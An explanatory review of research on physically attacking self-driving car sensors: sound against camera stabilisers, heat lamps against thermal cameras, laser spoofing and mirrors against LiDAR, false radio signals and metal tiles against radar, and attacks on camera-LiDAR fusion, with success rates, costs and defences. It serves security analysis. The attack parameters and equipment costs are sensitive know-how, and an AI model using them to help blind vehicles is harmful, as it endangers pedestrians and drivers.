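Some cameras have a stabiliser, in which a small motion sensor measures shaking and a motor shifts the lens or image sensor to compensate. Sound at the right pitch makes the motion sensor vibrate, and the stabiliser then corrects for movement that isn't happening. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) credits a 2021 attack called Poltergeist with showing that this can blur the image.

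If the lens moves as d(t) = α sin(ωt), it slows down at each end of its swing and spends most of the exposure there. A blurred object then appears with a double edge instead of an even smear, as *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) explains. According to the same paper, the sound must match the motion sensor's narrow resonant band and reach it at about 110 decibels, and the lens can shift the image by only 1% to 3% of its width. In an image 1,920 pixels wide, that is 19 to 58 pixels, enough to ruin the image of a distant sign but not to hide a nearby lorry.

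Attacking a camera with sound from the roadside is very difficult because sound weakens with distance. In the open it loses about 20 decibels between 1 and 10 metres, so a loudspeaker 10 metres away would have to produce about 130 decibels at 1 metre to deliver about 110 at the camera. It would have to be louder still if the camera were behind a windscreen. The pitch must also suit the particular sensor, so the attacker needs the same model of camera to test on.

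Guo and colleagues add that Poltergeist disrupted detection in single frames and was not designed to keep the error stable as a car moved. *Giving AI a Headache* (2026) extends the tests to more pitches and a newer detector, using live footage from an off-the-shelf camera. A survey, *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), describes using sound to trigger an adversarial patch that has no effect until the image blurs. This would let an attacker leave the patch in place and choose which vehicle to attack.

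Foam or other insulation around the motion sensor weakens the sound. *Banshee* (2026), which concerns cameras on motorised mounts, also suggests comparing the sensor's readings with the movement visible in the images, because the two normally agree but diverge under attack. A camera without a stabiliser is not vulnerable to this attack.

Strong radio interference can induce false signals in a camera's circuits or disrupt the transfer of image data, as in the GlitchHiker attack discussed in *Understanding Impacts of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Object Detection* (2024). *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2025) describes bands of false colour caused by the same kind of interference.

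*Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?* (Liao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) studied how such distortions affect networks that interpret traffic scenes, using simulated images because real attack data are hard to obtain. The study therefore helps to estimate the harm once an image is distorted, but not the chance that someone at the roadside could distort it. Defences are also at an early stage, and *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2026) is among the newest.

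### Heat and thermal cameras

Thermal cameras record the heat that objects give off, so they can pick out a pedestrian in darkness or fog. Companies including Zoox and Nuro have added them to automated vehicles, but most cars have none. In *The Heat is On*, Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues (2026) found three weaknesses that an attacker can exploit with a 20-dollar heat lamp.

The first is in the step that adjusts contrast. A thermal camera has to convert thousands of heat levels into 256 shades of grey. In scenes with widely varied temperatures, it may simply stretch the range from coldest to hottest:

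output = α · (I − I_min) / (I_max − I_min) · 255

Here, I is a pixel's heat reading and α is a constant for the camera. Suppose α is 1, the readings run from 6,500 to 7,500, and a pedestrian reads 7,400. The pedestrian's output is then about 230, which is nearly white. If a lamp in view raises the maximum reading to 9,500, the output falls to about 77, and the pedestrian fades into the background.

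The researchers drove a car at 40 km/h towards a pedestrian standing beside the lamp, starting 50 metres away. With one camera, all three detection networks missed the pedestrian every time. The miss rate was 93% to 100% with a second camera and 43% to 78% with a third. The attacker did not need to know the networks. However, the researchers had set the first camera to stretch contrast in this simple way. In a standard set of driving images, 19% to 32% would trigger this behaviour, depending on the camera's settings.

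The second weakness lets an attacker create false pedestrians. Every few minutes, the camera estimates the drift in each pixel and subtracts it from later images. If a hot object is in view at that moment, the camera subtracts too much, and a dark shape remains after the object has gone. After the cameras were exposed to a person-shaped lamp, the networks detected a false pedestrian in at least 92%, 84% and 55% of images from the three cameras during a 500-metre drive at 40 km/h. But the lamp first had to stay half a metre from two of the cameras, or 3 metres from the third, for 5 to 83 seconds. An attacker could try this at a red light if they could get that close unnoticed.

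The third weakness is a reflection inside the lens, which makes a copy of the hot shape appear on the opposite side of the image. The attack using this reflection worked only within about 2 metres. At 2.5 km/h, between 24% and 76% of images contained a false detection.

Adding an ordinary camera does not reliably solve the problem. Bhupathiraju and colleagues added the contrast effect to the thermal half of stored image pairs and left the visible half unchanged. The accuracy score for pedestrians, which had been at least 0.94 out of 1, fell by 0.80 in one fusion network and by 0.31 in another.

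The defences change the camera's own processing. One ignores extreme hot spots during contrast adjustment, which restored pedestrian detection to at least 96%. Another pauses the drift correction for any pixel that keeps warming for too long. A third dims the area of the image opposite a very hot object. This removed every false reflection in the tests, but it would presumably also dim a real pedestrian in that area.

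Attackers can also disguise a person's heat directly, as Zhu, Li and colleagues (2021) did with a board of bulbs in *Fooling thermal infrared pedestrian detectors in real world using small bulbs*. According to *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026), such boards cost about 5 dollars and reduced a detector's average precision by 34.5% in recorded video. Using one requires less knowledge of the camera than the lamp attacks do, but someone has to carry it.

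### Signals compared with print

A signal leaves no sticker for the police or a road crew to find, although the car's own recordings may still show it. The attacker can also wait for one particular car and target only that one, which isn't possible with a printed sign. But someone usually has to be present with working equipment, and often has to aim it. Pulsed light and lasers must hit the lens. GhostStripe avoids this by lighting the sign, but it still has to track the car and can attack only one at a time. A hacked billboard or a roadside heat lamp needs no aiming and could affect many cars, but the attacker can't choose which ones.

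GhostStripe, like the roadside laser scored earlier, is harder to copy than a printed attack because it needs purpose-built electronics and careful measurements at each site. Projected images are the exception, since they need only ordinary equipment and a picture.

A car that detects a signal attack still needs a safe way to respond. Guo and colleagues expect a car that detects unstable sign readings to hand control to the driver or stop safely, which makes the attack less dangerous. But stopping a driverless car may be the attacker's goal. A better response is to discard only the corrupted data and keep driving using the rest, as the exposure and heat defences try to do, but this works only if enough good data remain.

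To attack a camera with signals, an attacker needs a position near the road and usually a clear line of sight. The knowledge required ranges from none, for projected images, to the camera's specifications and a working copy of the network, for GhostStripe. The equipment ranges from a cheap lamp or projector to purpose-built electronics. Most of these attacks affect one car at a time. In the strongest demonstration, a stop sign shown on a screen for half a second made a Tesla on Autopilot stop in the road.

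## Can LiDAR be made to see or miss objects from the roadside?

A camera records whatever light reaches it, but a LiDAR times the echoes of its own infrared pulses, so a projected picture has little effect on it. To change the LiDAR's measurements, an attacker has to send it laser pulses at the right moments, interfere with its electronics, or redirect its pulses with something like a mirror.

### How a false pulse becomes a false point

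A LiDAR calculates distance from the time an echo takes to arrive:

d = c · t / 2

Here d is the distance, c is the speed of light (about 30 cm per nanosecond, a billionth of a second), and t is the time between sending the pulse and receiving its echo. Dividing by two accounts for the journey out and back. An echo that arrives 100 nanoseconds late makes a point appear 15 metres too far away. The LiDAR takes the point's direction from where it was aiming at that moment, so an attacker who controls the timing controls where along that line the point appears.

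If a false pulse is stronger than the real echo, the LiDAR can record the false one instead. Injection attacks use this to add points that resemble an obstacle, and removal attacks use it to replace the points on a real object. Some removal attacks move those points far away, or so close to the sensor that it discards them. Others fire so many pulses that the points scatter and no longer form a recognisable shape.

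The earliest attacks could not place a point closer than the attacker's own device. *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors*, from 2015, describes laboratory tests in which researchers relayed a LiDAR's pulses back to it. If the device is D metres away and returns each pulse after a delay τ, the LiDAR calculates

d = D + c · τ / 2

A device that only copies pulses cannot return them before it receives them, so its delay τ is never negative. To create a point 5 metres from the LiDAR with a device 20 metres away, the attacker must fire 100 nanoseconds before the LiDAR's own pulse arrives. This is possible with older LiDARs because they fire in a fixed sequence, so an attacker who detects one pulse can calculate when the next ones will arrive. By 2017, researchers had used this method to create points closer to the LiDAR than their device.

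### From false points to false cars

A few false points do not necessarily make the driving software report an obstacle. Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, tested whether they would in Baidu's Apollo. They measured indoors which false points their laser could produce in a real LiDAR, added these points to point clouds Baidu had recorded on Californian roads, and ran Apollo's perception software on the combined data.

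Their laser could produce about 100 false points, roughly 60 of them reliably, within a horizontal angle of 8 degrees. The researchers first replayed recorded attacks unchanged, then moved the points to 100 different angles around the car, and finally tried 100 random shapes 4 to 6 metres away. Apollo never reported an obstacle. One likely reason is that the false objects were too small. At 5 metres, 8 degrees covers a width of about 70 cm, while the back of a car 1.8 metres wide covers about 20 degrees.

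The researchers then used Apollo's own network to calculate a better arrangement. They looked for the false points T′ that minimise

L(x ⊕ Φ(T′); M), with T′ ∈ A

A is the set of point patterns the laser can produce. Apollo divides the road into a grid seen from above and calculates features for each cell, such as the number of points and the greatest height. Φ converts the false points into these features, and ⊕ merges them with the real features x, adding the numbers of points but keeping only the greater of the two heights. M is the network, and the loss L falls as the network comes closer to reporting an obstacle.

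Adjusting the pattern in small steps succeeded only 30% of the time, because the search often got stuck on a pattern that no small change would improve. Starting the search from many different positions raised the average success rate to around 75%. In Apollo's simulator, the resulting obstacle made a moving car brake suddenly and kept another from moving off at a junction. But the search needed white-box access to Apollo, and the attack never took place on a road.

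In 2020, Sun and colleagues designed an injection attack that no longer required the attacker to know the target car's network, because it exploited a weakness common to several detectors. Real cars return few points when far away or partly hidden behind other vehicles, so detectors learn to accept such sparse patterns. The attack injected one of these patterns close to the target car, where a real car would return far more points.

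### Newer LiDARs make injection harder

Most of this research used a single LiDAR model, the Velodyne VLP-16. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) tested attacks on nine models from two generations, with three main types of object detector. The assumptions behind the earlier attacks held for the VLP-16 but failed for the other eight, which were all newer.

One reason is timing randomisation, which varies when the LiDAR fires. If an attacker's prediction of the firing time is wrong by δ, the false point moves by c · δ / 2. Errors that vary over a range of 100 nanoseconds would spread the points of a false car over 15 metres, and the detector would no longer find a car.

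Some newer LiDARs also use pulse fingerprinting. They appear to send two pulses for each measurement, separated by a gap that changes randomly, and to accept an echo only if it has the same gap. Manufacturers introduced both features to stop nearby LiDARs from interfering with each other, so any protection against attackers is a side effect.

Removal depends less on timing than injection does. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* also introduced high-frequency removal, which floods the LiDAR with pulses without trying to match its firing sequence. The attacker does not need to know where each false point will land, as long as the real points disappear. IoT World Today's *Self-Driving Tech Vulnerable to Attack, Study Finds* reports that the newer sensors effectively deterred injection, but that removal worked on both generations. Against a LiDAR with fingerprinting, however, high-frequency removal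 succeeded only 2.1% of the time.

On newer LiDARs, laser attacks can hide a real object more easily than they can create a false one, because only injection needs precise timing. However, the attack has to keep hiding the object, since the car may need only a few undisrupted scans to detect it. With road signs, the car's memory has the opposite effect, making it easier to create a false sign than to hide a real one.

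### Hiding a pedestrian from a car at 60 km/h

Until recently, researchers had tested these attacks only on stationary or very slow-moving LiDARs, and from no more than 15 metres away. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, February 2025) presented a roadside device that could keep a laser on a car travelling at 60 km/h from 110 metres away.

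Aiming is difficult at that distance, because an error of 1 degree moves the beam by 1.7 metres at 100 metres. An ordinary camera could not reliably find the LiDAR even from 10 metres, because the sensor looked too small in the image. But a LiDAR constantly emits infrared light, which an infrared camera can detect from much further away. The device followed that light automatically and covered an area about 100 times as large as earlier attack lasers did, so small aiming errors mattered less.

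The researchers tested the attack on a rented private road. A person stood 2 metres to the side of the lane and 10 metres from the device. A human driver approached in a car with a LiDAR on its roof, making four runs at each speed from 10 to 60 km/h. The attack began when the car was about 100 metres from the pedestrian, but the researchers measured success only between 70 and 20 metres, after the car had reached its target speed. At 60 km/h, the car covered that distance in 3 seconds.

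The table compares how often a detection network missed the pedestrian at 60 km/h with and without an attack. The Hesai AT128 uses fingerprinting, but the researchers did not identify the Livox Horizon, a newer LiDAR, as using it.

| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, attacked | Horizon, no attack | AT128, attacked | AT128, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
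| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 68% |

Against the Horizon, high-frequency removal alone, without synchronisation, hid the pedestrian at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away. Higher speeds did not weaken the attack. The sample is small, though. If the LiDAR scans ten times a second, four runs give about 24 scans for each ten-metre stretch, so 96% would mean the network detected the pedestrian in about one of them.

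At 60 km/h, 20 metres is also roughly the distance a car needs to stop, excluding reaction time. If the car first detects a pedestrian in its path at 20 metres and needs half a second to start braking, it travels 8 metres in that time and hits the pedestrian at about 39 km/h.

To attack LiDARs with fingerprinting, Sato and colleagues designed a second method, called adaptive high-frequency removal. A burst of attack pulses can match the LiDAR's secret gap by chance. In the ideal case, the probability is

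P = min(1, T_α / T_A)

where T_α is the timing error that the LiDAR tolerates and T_A is the gap between attack pulses. If the tolerance is a fifth of that gap, one attempt in five succeeds. More frequent pulses improve the odds, but they also overheat the laser and weaken it. The adaptive attack therefore fires rapidly only while the LiDAR is scanning the object that the attacker wants to hide, and the laser can cool down the rest of the time. This requires a rough idea of when the LiDAR scans each direction, which makes it a grey-box attack.

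The method worked very well on stationary sensors. Indoors, it removed all the points in the target area from the AT128's scan and 96% of them from the scan of the Hesai XT32, another fingerprinted model. Ordinary high-frequency removal reached at most 20%. Outdoors, the method hid a parked car 12 metres from the XT32 in 98% of scans over 15 seconds.

The results on the moving car were much weaker. The attack clearly hid the pedestrian from the AT128 at distances over 40 metres, but between 20 and 30 metres the network missed the pedestrian about as often with the attack as without it. The researchers blame their receiver, which sometimes failed to detect the LiDAR's pulses and so did not trigger the laser. A car that first detects a pedestrian at 30 metres and reacts within half a second can still stop, but only by braking almost as hard as possible. The test therefore shows that fingerprinting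 does not rule out hiding a pedestrian at high speed, but it does not show that this attack would cause a collision.

### The crash test at walking pace

In the tests at 60 km/h, a person drove the car, which did not react to the LiDAR data. To find out what an automated vehicle would do, Sato and colleagues used a small development vehicle controlled by Autoware, an open-source driving system. They placed an inflatable mock car, about the size of an SUV, in its path.

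Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 metres before the mock car. With high-frequency removal, it failed to detect the mock car and drove into it. The researchers limited this test to 5 km/h to avoid damage. In a separate injection test at up to 15 km/h, the vehicle stopped in front of a wall that did not exist and stayed there until the attack ended. Both attacks succeeded at the system level in closed-loop tests with real hardware, but the researchers give no success rate for either.

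The low speed made aiming easier, but the attack also had to last longer. A vehicle moving at 5 km/h needs almost half a minute to cover 40 metres and can stop in well under a metre, so the obstacle has to stay hidden almost until impact. The test's bigger weakness is that the vehicle had an older LiDAR and that Autoware grouped nearby points into objects with a simple clustering method instead of a neural network. No published test has combined high speed, a LiDAR with fingerprinting and a vehicle that drives itself.

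The researchers also injected a false wall in front of a car driven at 60 km/h, again using the older LiDAR. At 20 to 30 metres, the wall averaged about 1,000 points and spanned about 10 degrees, or around 4.5 metres, which is wider than a typical lane. A driving system that accepted it as real would have to brake hard. This attack requires exact knowledge of the LiDAR's firing sequence, and timing randomisation defeats it.

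All of these attacks depend on the site. The researchers assumed a straight, flat road and a LiDAR at a known, constant height, because their device turned only from side to side. They argue that cars rarely drive fast on uneven or winding roads, and that vertical tracking would not be hard to add at low speeds. An attacker would also have to set up the device beside the road unnoticed and keep other vehicles from blocking the beam.

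The device cost about $2,300, plus more than $10,000 for laboratory instruments and a laptop. Its inventors see no major technical obstacle to using it on public roads, but they acknowledge that doing so would take a lot of engineering and that robotaxis may have their own countermeasures. Before publishing, they warned five LiDAR suppliers and eight companies that develop automated driving, according to Sato and colleagues. One carmaker asked for more time to investigate.

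### Mirrors and false shadows

An attacker can also attack a LiDAR without using a laser. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of physical attacks on LiDAR, describes objects whose shape causes errors in the detection network, as well as mirrors and polished metal that reflect the pulses in unexpected directions.

*Seeing is Deceiving* (Yahia, Alla and colleagues, 2025) studied attacks with flat mirrors. Suppose a pulse hits a mirror 10 metres ahead, bounces sideways to a wall 5 metres from the mirror, and returns the same way. The LiDAR calculates the point's position as if the pulse had travelled in a straight line, so it reports a point 15 metres ahead. If enough pulses do this, a false obstacle appears. If the mirror instead stands in front of a real object and reflects the pulses towards the sky, no echo returns and the object disappears.

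Timing randomisation and fingerprinting do not help against mirrors, because the echoes come from the LiDAR's own pulses. In a follow-up study listed in USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026), the group tested mirrors on a vehicle running Autoware. A 0.18-square-metre mirror costing less than 60 dollars created a false object that the software classified as a vehicle with 74% confidence. The errors spread through the driving software and triggered emergency braking. A mirror is much cheaper than a laser and needs no electronics, but its effect depends on the angles between the car, the mirror and the surroundings, which change as the car moves.

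Detectors can also react to missing points. A real object blocks LiDAR pulses and leaves an empty area behind it, like a shadow. In *Invisible but Detected*, Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues created false shadows that a detector interpreted as objects. Their proposed defence, BB-Validator, had a 100% success rate and preserved the accuracy of ordinary detection.

### Making the car lose its position

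Many automated vehicles also use LiDAR to work out where they are. The software compares each new scan with earlier scans or a map, then looks for the movement that makes them fit best. In a simple version, it finds the rotation R and shift s that minimise

Σ ‖R pᵢ + s − qᵢ‖²

where pᵢ is a point in the new scan and qᵢ is the matching point in the old one. If no rotation is involved and the software gives all points equal weight, the estimated shift is the average of the shifts of the individual points. If 20% of the matched points are false and have all moved by 5 metres, the estimated position is wrong by 1 metre. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has only 85 cm of space on each side. Real software tries to discard points that do not fit, so an attacker has to make the false ones look plausible.

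The SLAMSpoof attack (SLAM stands for simultaneous localisation and mapping) uses laser injection to cause this kind of error. Such attacks often fail in cities and indoors, where walls, poles and corners provide many reliable points. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) made the attack more effective in these places by choosing the shape of the false points and changing it over time to suit the matching method. They also propose a defence that estimates the vehicle's movement from its motion sensors alone. If this estimate disagrees with the LiDAR estimate, the software can detect the attack and limit the error. Lasers do not affect the motion sensors, but these drift over time and can replace LiDAR only for a limited period.

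Mirrors can cause similar errors. *MirrorDrift* (2026) describes an outdoor test in which a full-length mirror disrupted localisation on an electric wheelchair. The wheelchair carried an AT128, the LiDAR model whose fingerprinting had made laser removal difficult at high speed. However, a wheelchair moves slowly, and people would easily spot the mirror on a road.

### Radio interference and tape on the sensor

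Radio interference can disturb the electronics inside a LiDAR, as it can in a camera. An attack called PhantomLiDAR, published in 2025, used it to distort, add and remove points in the output of commercial LiDARs, and to switch a sensor off. The attacker does not have to aim a narrow laser beam at the sensor, but radio signals weaken with distance. At long range, producing the same field strength twice as far away takes four times the transmitter power. The attack is therefore more plausible against a parked or waiting car than against one passing on a fast road.

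An attacker who can touch the car has a simpler option, which Calipari, Kühr and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich call a perspective-shift attack. They used a transparent film that bends light by a fixed angle. The sensor continues to work, but it measures in a different direction from the one the software assumes. The attacker has to stick the film over the sensor, as Laskov (2026) points out in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*, and drivers rarely check their sensors for it.

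The Munich group tested the film in a laboratory and on an automated research vehicle. According to the abstract published by USENIX, a 20-degree shift severely affected LiDAR-based estimates of the vehicle's movement and camera-based lane detection. The errors could make a vehicle cross into the opposite lane. A shift of this size makes an object 10 metres straight ahead appear about 3.4 metres to one side, roughly the width of a lane.

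The film made objects appear in the wrong place but had little effect on the detector's confidence scores, so a car that checks only those scores would miss the problem. The researchers suggest looking for optical traces of the film and checking whether the scene makes sense. For example, software could compare the direction the lane seems to run with the direction the car is moving.

This attack requires no electronics, aiming or knowledge of the network. But it affects only one vehicle, and the attacker needs time alone with it. A robotaxi company that inspects and cleans its sensors regularly would probably find the film sooner than a private owner.

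### Stronger fingerprints and safer failures

Sato and colleagues recommend newer LiDARs with as much timing randomisation and fingerprinting as possible. More complex fingerprints would be harder to match by chance, but they require more pulses per measurement. Doubling the number of pulses at the same strength doubles the average laser power, which could exceed the eye-safety limit.

A manufacturer could improve the fingerprints while keeping the total power constant by making each pulse weaker, but this reduces the range at which the LiDAR can detect real objects. For a large surface that fills the beam, the strength of the echo falls with the square of the distance. If each pulse has half the energy and the receiver needs the same echo strength as before, the maximum range falls by a factor of √2, for example from 200 metres to about 141.

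Software can also look for signs of an attack. High-frequency removal leaves randomly scattered points, which the researchers expect to be fairly easy to recognise. The car could then treat the affected area as unmeasured rather than empty, and slow down.

A real car blocks the pulses behind it, whereas a few injected points may leave echoes from the road or buildings behind them. Sun's group proposed checking for this inconsistency. Mirrors are harder to defend against because their reflections obey the laws of optics, and *MirrorGuard* (2026) is one of the newest attempts at a defence. These checks on incoming light can't be relied on if someone has already planted malware in the LiDAR, as in *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026).

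Defences have been difficult to compare because each group tested its own attacks on its own data. *ATLAS* (2026) provides a common benchmark of more than 460,000 point clouds, based on 195 recorded drives from Waymo's public dataset. Its attacks inject objects with varying positions and numbers of points, or remove points across angles of 10 to 60 degrees at the rates Sato's group measured. It also models how an attack begins and develops over time, which matters for software that tracks objects across several scans. Because the drives are recorded, the benchmark cannot show how a car would react.

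Having several LiDARs may protect a car less than expected. Sato's device can track only one, but manufacturers tend to avoid overlapping scans because the sensors interfere with each other. Only one LiDAR may therefore cover the area the attacker wants to hide. Cameras and radar provide more independent evidence, although attackers can target them too.

A laser attack on a LiDAR requires a roadside position with a clear line of sight, purpose-built equipment and considerable skill. Hiding real objects requires little or no knowledge of the target LiDAR, but injecting fake ones requires knowing its exact firing sequence. Each device can attack only one car at a time. The strongest demonstrations hid a pedestrian from a newer LiDAR at 60 km/h in at least 96% of measurements down to 20 metres, and made an automated vehicle hit a mock car at about 5 km/h.

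## Do radar and sensor fusion close the gap?

Laser pulses aimed at a LiDAR do not create a pedestrian in a camera image, and a sticker on a sign barely changes a LiDAR's point cloud. It is therefore harder for an attacker to fool several sensors at once, in the same place, than to fool one. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) states the reasoning behind fusion as a defence, which is that some way of combining the readings gives the right answer as long as one sensor remains unaffected.

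If attacks on each of a car's three main sensors worked 30% of the time, independently of one another, all three sensors would be wrong together in about 3% of attempts (0.3³). But a single object might affect all three, in which case the attacks would not be independent. The calculation also assumes that radar is no easier to fool than the other sensors. Even when only one sensor is fooled, the car's software might trust it over the others.

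### How radar measures distance and speed

A car's radar sends out radio waves in short sweeps called chirps, during which the frequency rises steadily. By the time an echo returns, the radar is already transmitting at a higher frequency. The difference f between the two frequencies gives the distance:

d = c · f / (2S)

Here c is the speed of light and S is the rate at which the frequency rises. If S is 50 megahertz per microsecond, the echo from a car 30 metres away arrives after 0.2 microseconds, and the frequency difference is 10 megahertz.

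To measure speed, the radar compares successive chirps. An object moving at speed v changes its distance by vT in the time T between two chirps. This shifts the phase of the echo, its position within the wave cycle, by

φ = 4πvT / λ

where λ is the wavelength, about 3.9 millimetres for a typical car radar. A car approaching at 10 metres per second moves only 0.2 millimetres in 20 microseconds, but this shifts the phase by about 37 degrees.

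The radar turns a few hundred chirps into a grid of distance against speed. It reports an object where the signal in a cell is much stronger than the average of the cells around it. This threshold rises and falls with the surrounding signal, which prevents false alarms in noisy areas but also lets an attacker hide objects.

### False radio signals

To create a false object, an attacker imitates the radar's chirps, with a delay that matches the false distance and a phase shift that matches the false speed. Most early attacks assumed that the attacker already knew the radar's settings. *MadRadar* (Hunt, Angell and colleagues, 2023) presented a black-box system that listens to the radar, estimates its settings and predicts the next transmission. The predicted timing has to be very accurate, because an error of 20 nanoseconds moves the false object by 3 metres.

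MadRadar can also hide a real object by sending slightly mismatched chirps, which spread their energy over the cells around the object. Suppose the radar reports a cell only if it is at least five times as strong as its neighbours. A car with a strength of 100 among neighbours of 5 is reported. If the attacker adds 40 to every cell in the area, the car's cell rises to 140 and its neighbours to 45. The ratio drops to about 3, so the radar does not report the car, although its echo is as strong as before.

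In simulations at the frequencies car radars use, MadRadar placed false objects in over 90% of attacked measurements, and 90% of those objects were within 1.3 metres of the intended distance. Hiding real objects worked poorly when they were closer than about 25 metres and the attacker was 75 metres away. An echo from a compact object weakens with the fourth power of distance, because the signal spreads out on the way out and back, so a nearby car's echo can overpower the attacker's signal. A car that first detects an obstacle at 25 metres can stop in time from 50 km/h if it brakes hard, but not from 100 km/h.

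The physical tests were less realistic. Hunt and colleagues built both the attacking device and the target radar from general-purpose radio equipment that ran at 1.5 gigahertz, while car radar uses 76 to 81 gigahertz. Their radar could separate objects only if they were about 6 metres apart, compared with 4 centimetres for the best car radars. In one test, the attacker and the radar stood 15 metres apart while a car drove away at about 32 km/h. The radar lost the car as soon as the attack began. In another, the radar showed the departing car as approaching. The attack also worked from one moving vehicle against another, but these were case studies without a success rate. According to the researchers, a full-scale version would need hardware costing tens of thousands of dollars.

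Other groups have attacked real car radars. *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* (2022) describes wireless attacks between 76 and 78 gigahertz that created several false moving objects at chosen angles and used noise to remove real ones. A device called mmSpoof reflects the radar's own signal back with an altered frequency, so it does not have to generate chirps. It spoofed commercial car radars from more than 100 metres away, according to the survey *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025). Creating false objects for a real car radar is therefore feasible, but there is weaker evidence that an attacker can hide a chosen object from a car radar whose settings are unknown.

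A radar could vary the timing of its chirps at random, as newer LiDARs vary their pulses. When Hunt and colleagues gave their target radar random timing, typical shifts of a microsecond were enough to misplace a false object by 150 metres. MadRadar then switched to interference covering about 1,000 metres of distance, and the radar still missed the real car. Random timing therefore makes injection difficult but does not prevent removal, much as with LiDAR. Interference this broad should, however, be easier for the car to recognise.

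### Tilted metal tiles

An attacker can also manipulate radar without a transmitter. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2023), in *TileMask*, hid a car from radar with small objects covered in metal tiles at different angles. A tilted tile sends most of the signal away from the radar, as a tilted mirror does with light. The strength of the echo is roughly

A = A₀ · exp(−θ² / 2σ²)

where A₀ is the strongest possible echo, θ is the angle between the direction of the main reflection and the direction of the radar, and σ describes how widely the surface scatters the signal. At θ = σ, the echo has 61% of its full strength, and at twice that angle 14%. By calculating the angle of each tile, the attacker controls the pattern of echoes from the car.

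The attack targeted RODNet, a neural network that detects objects in radar data. The researchers mounted a radar on a Lincoln test car and drove it towards a black Honda with two of the objects on it. The attack had a success rate of 93%. Each object cost about 10 dollars to make, and thin posters could cover the tiles because radar passes through paper. An attacker could leave such a car at the roadside without staying nearby.

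This was a white-box attack on RODNet. It might not work on a radar that uses only the moving threshold, because the tiles change the pattern of the echoes without necessarily weakening the whole car's echo. Conversely, Zhu and colleagues found that earlier false-signal attacks changed the raw radar measurements but did not effectively fool a network that processed them. An attacker therefore needs to know which kind of processing the target car uses.

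### When the camera and LiDAR disagree

Suppose a car's camera network reports a pedestrian 20 metres ahead with a confidence of 0.9, while its LiDAR network reports nothing. An attacker may be hiding a real pedestrian from the LiDAR, or projecting an image of a pedestrian onto the road. The fusion software receives the same inputs in both cases.

When sensors disagree in late fusion, the car's response depends on the rule for combining their outputs. The car brakes if a detection from one sensor is enough, but drives on if both must detect the object. If the software averages the two confidence scores and requires at least 0.5, scores of 0.9 and 0 average to 0.45, so the car drives on despite one network's high confidence.

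The table shows how four rules change an attacker's chances, again assuming that independent attacks on each sensor work 30% of the time.

| Rule for reporting an object | Hiding attack succeeds | Appearing attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Camera or LiDAR is enough | 9% | 51% |
| Camera and LiDAR must agree | 51% | 9% |
| LiDAR decides | 30% | 30% |
| Two of camera, LiDAR and radar must agree | 22% | 22% |

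With two sensors, a fusion rule that makes it harder to hide a real object also makes it easier to fake one. The Tesla that braked for a projected pedestrian behaved as if detection by one sensor were enough to trigger braking. That is a sensible choice for protecting pedestrians, but it helps an attacker who only wants to stop the car. A third sensor improves protection against both attacks if the sensors fail independently.

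Early fusion has no fixed rule for combining sensors that engineers can inspect. The network learns how much weight to give each sensor from its training data, which may contain few examples of sensors being deliberately made to disagree. Cao and colleagues note that learned fusion can be more accurate, while fixed rules are easier to debug and let developers replace one network without retraining the others. Apollo and Autoware, the two open-source driving systems they studied, used fixed rules.

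### False points behind a real car

In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues tested whether fusion stops LiDAR spoofing. They first added false points to recorded street scenes without considering what the camera would show. The attack generally succeeded less than 5% of the time against three of four fusion algorithms. The fourth was more vulnerable, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack. This is good evidence that fusion stops a simple injection attack.

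The researchers then placed the false points where the camera already showed a car. A single camera does not measure distance, so a box around a car in the image could belong to an object anywhere in a pyramid that extends from the camera through the box. This region is called a frustum, and the method is called the frustum attack. False points inside the frustum agree with the camera's detection even if they are many metres from the real car.

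In one scene, a car 25 metres away returned 238 LiDAR points. The researchers added 20 random points centred 7 metres behind it. The fusion software reported a car at the false position and missed the real one, because it allowed only one object per camera detection. The camera had detected the car correctly, but the software treated that detection as support for the false LiDAR points.

All eight algorithms in the study were vulnerable, including three that used only LiDAR. For most algorithms, nearly every car between 15 and 60 metres away had at least one combination of point count and position that produced a false object. This result overstates an attacker's chances because it counts a car as vulnerable if any one of many combinations worked, and a real attacker cannot try them all on the same scene.

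A test with tracking software better shows what a sustained attack could do. In a simulated junction scene, the tracker accepted eight of ten injections made over two seconds. It then predicted a collision in just over a second, although the other car was stationary. In a simulated motorway scene, one second of false points made the car ahead appear to pull away, which could lead adaptive cruise control to speed up. Apollo also braked hard for a false object, but this was not a full closed-loop test because the researchers altered recorded data and replayed the resulting commands in a simulator.

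Some defences made matters worse by discarding real objects. One discards an object if many laser pulses seem to pass through it, since a solid car should block them. An attacker can exploit this check by adding points behind a real car, which at 50 metres made the defence discard the car in up to about 40% of attempts. Another defence, which examines the empty "shadow" behind each object, rejected most of the real objects in tests with the fusion algorithms.

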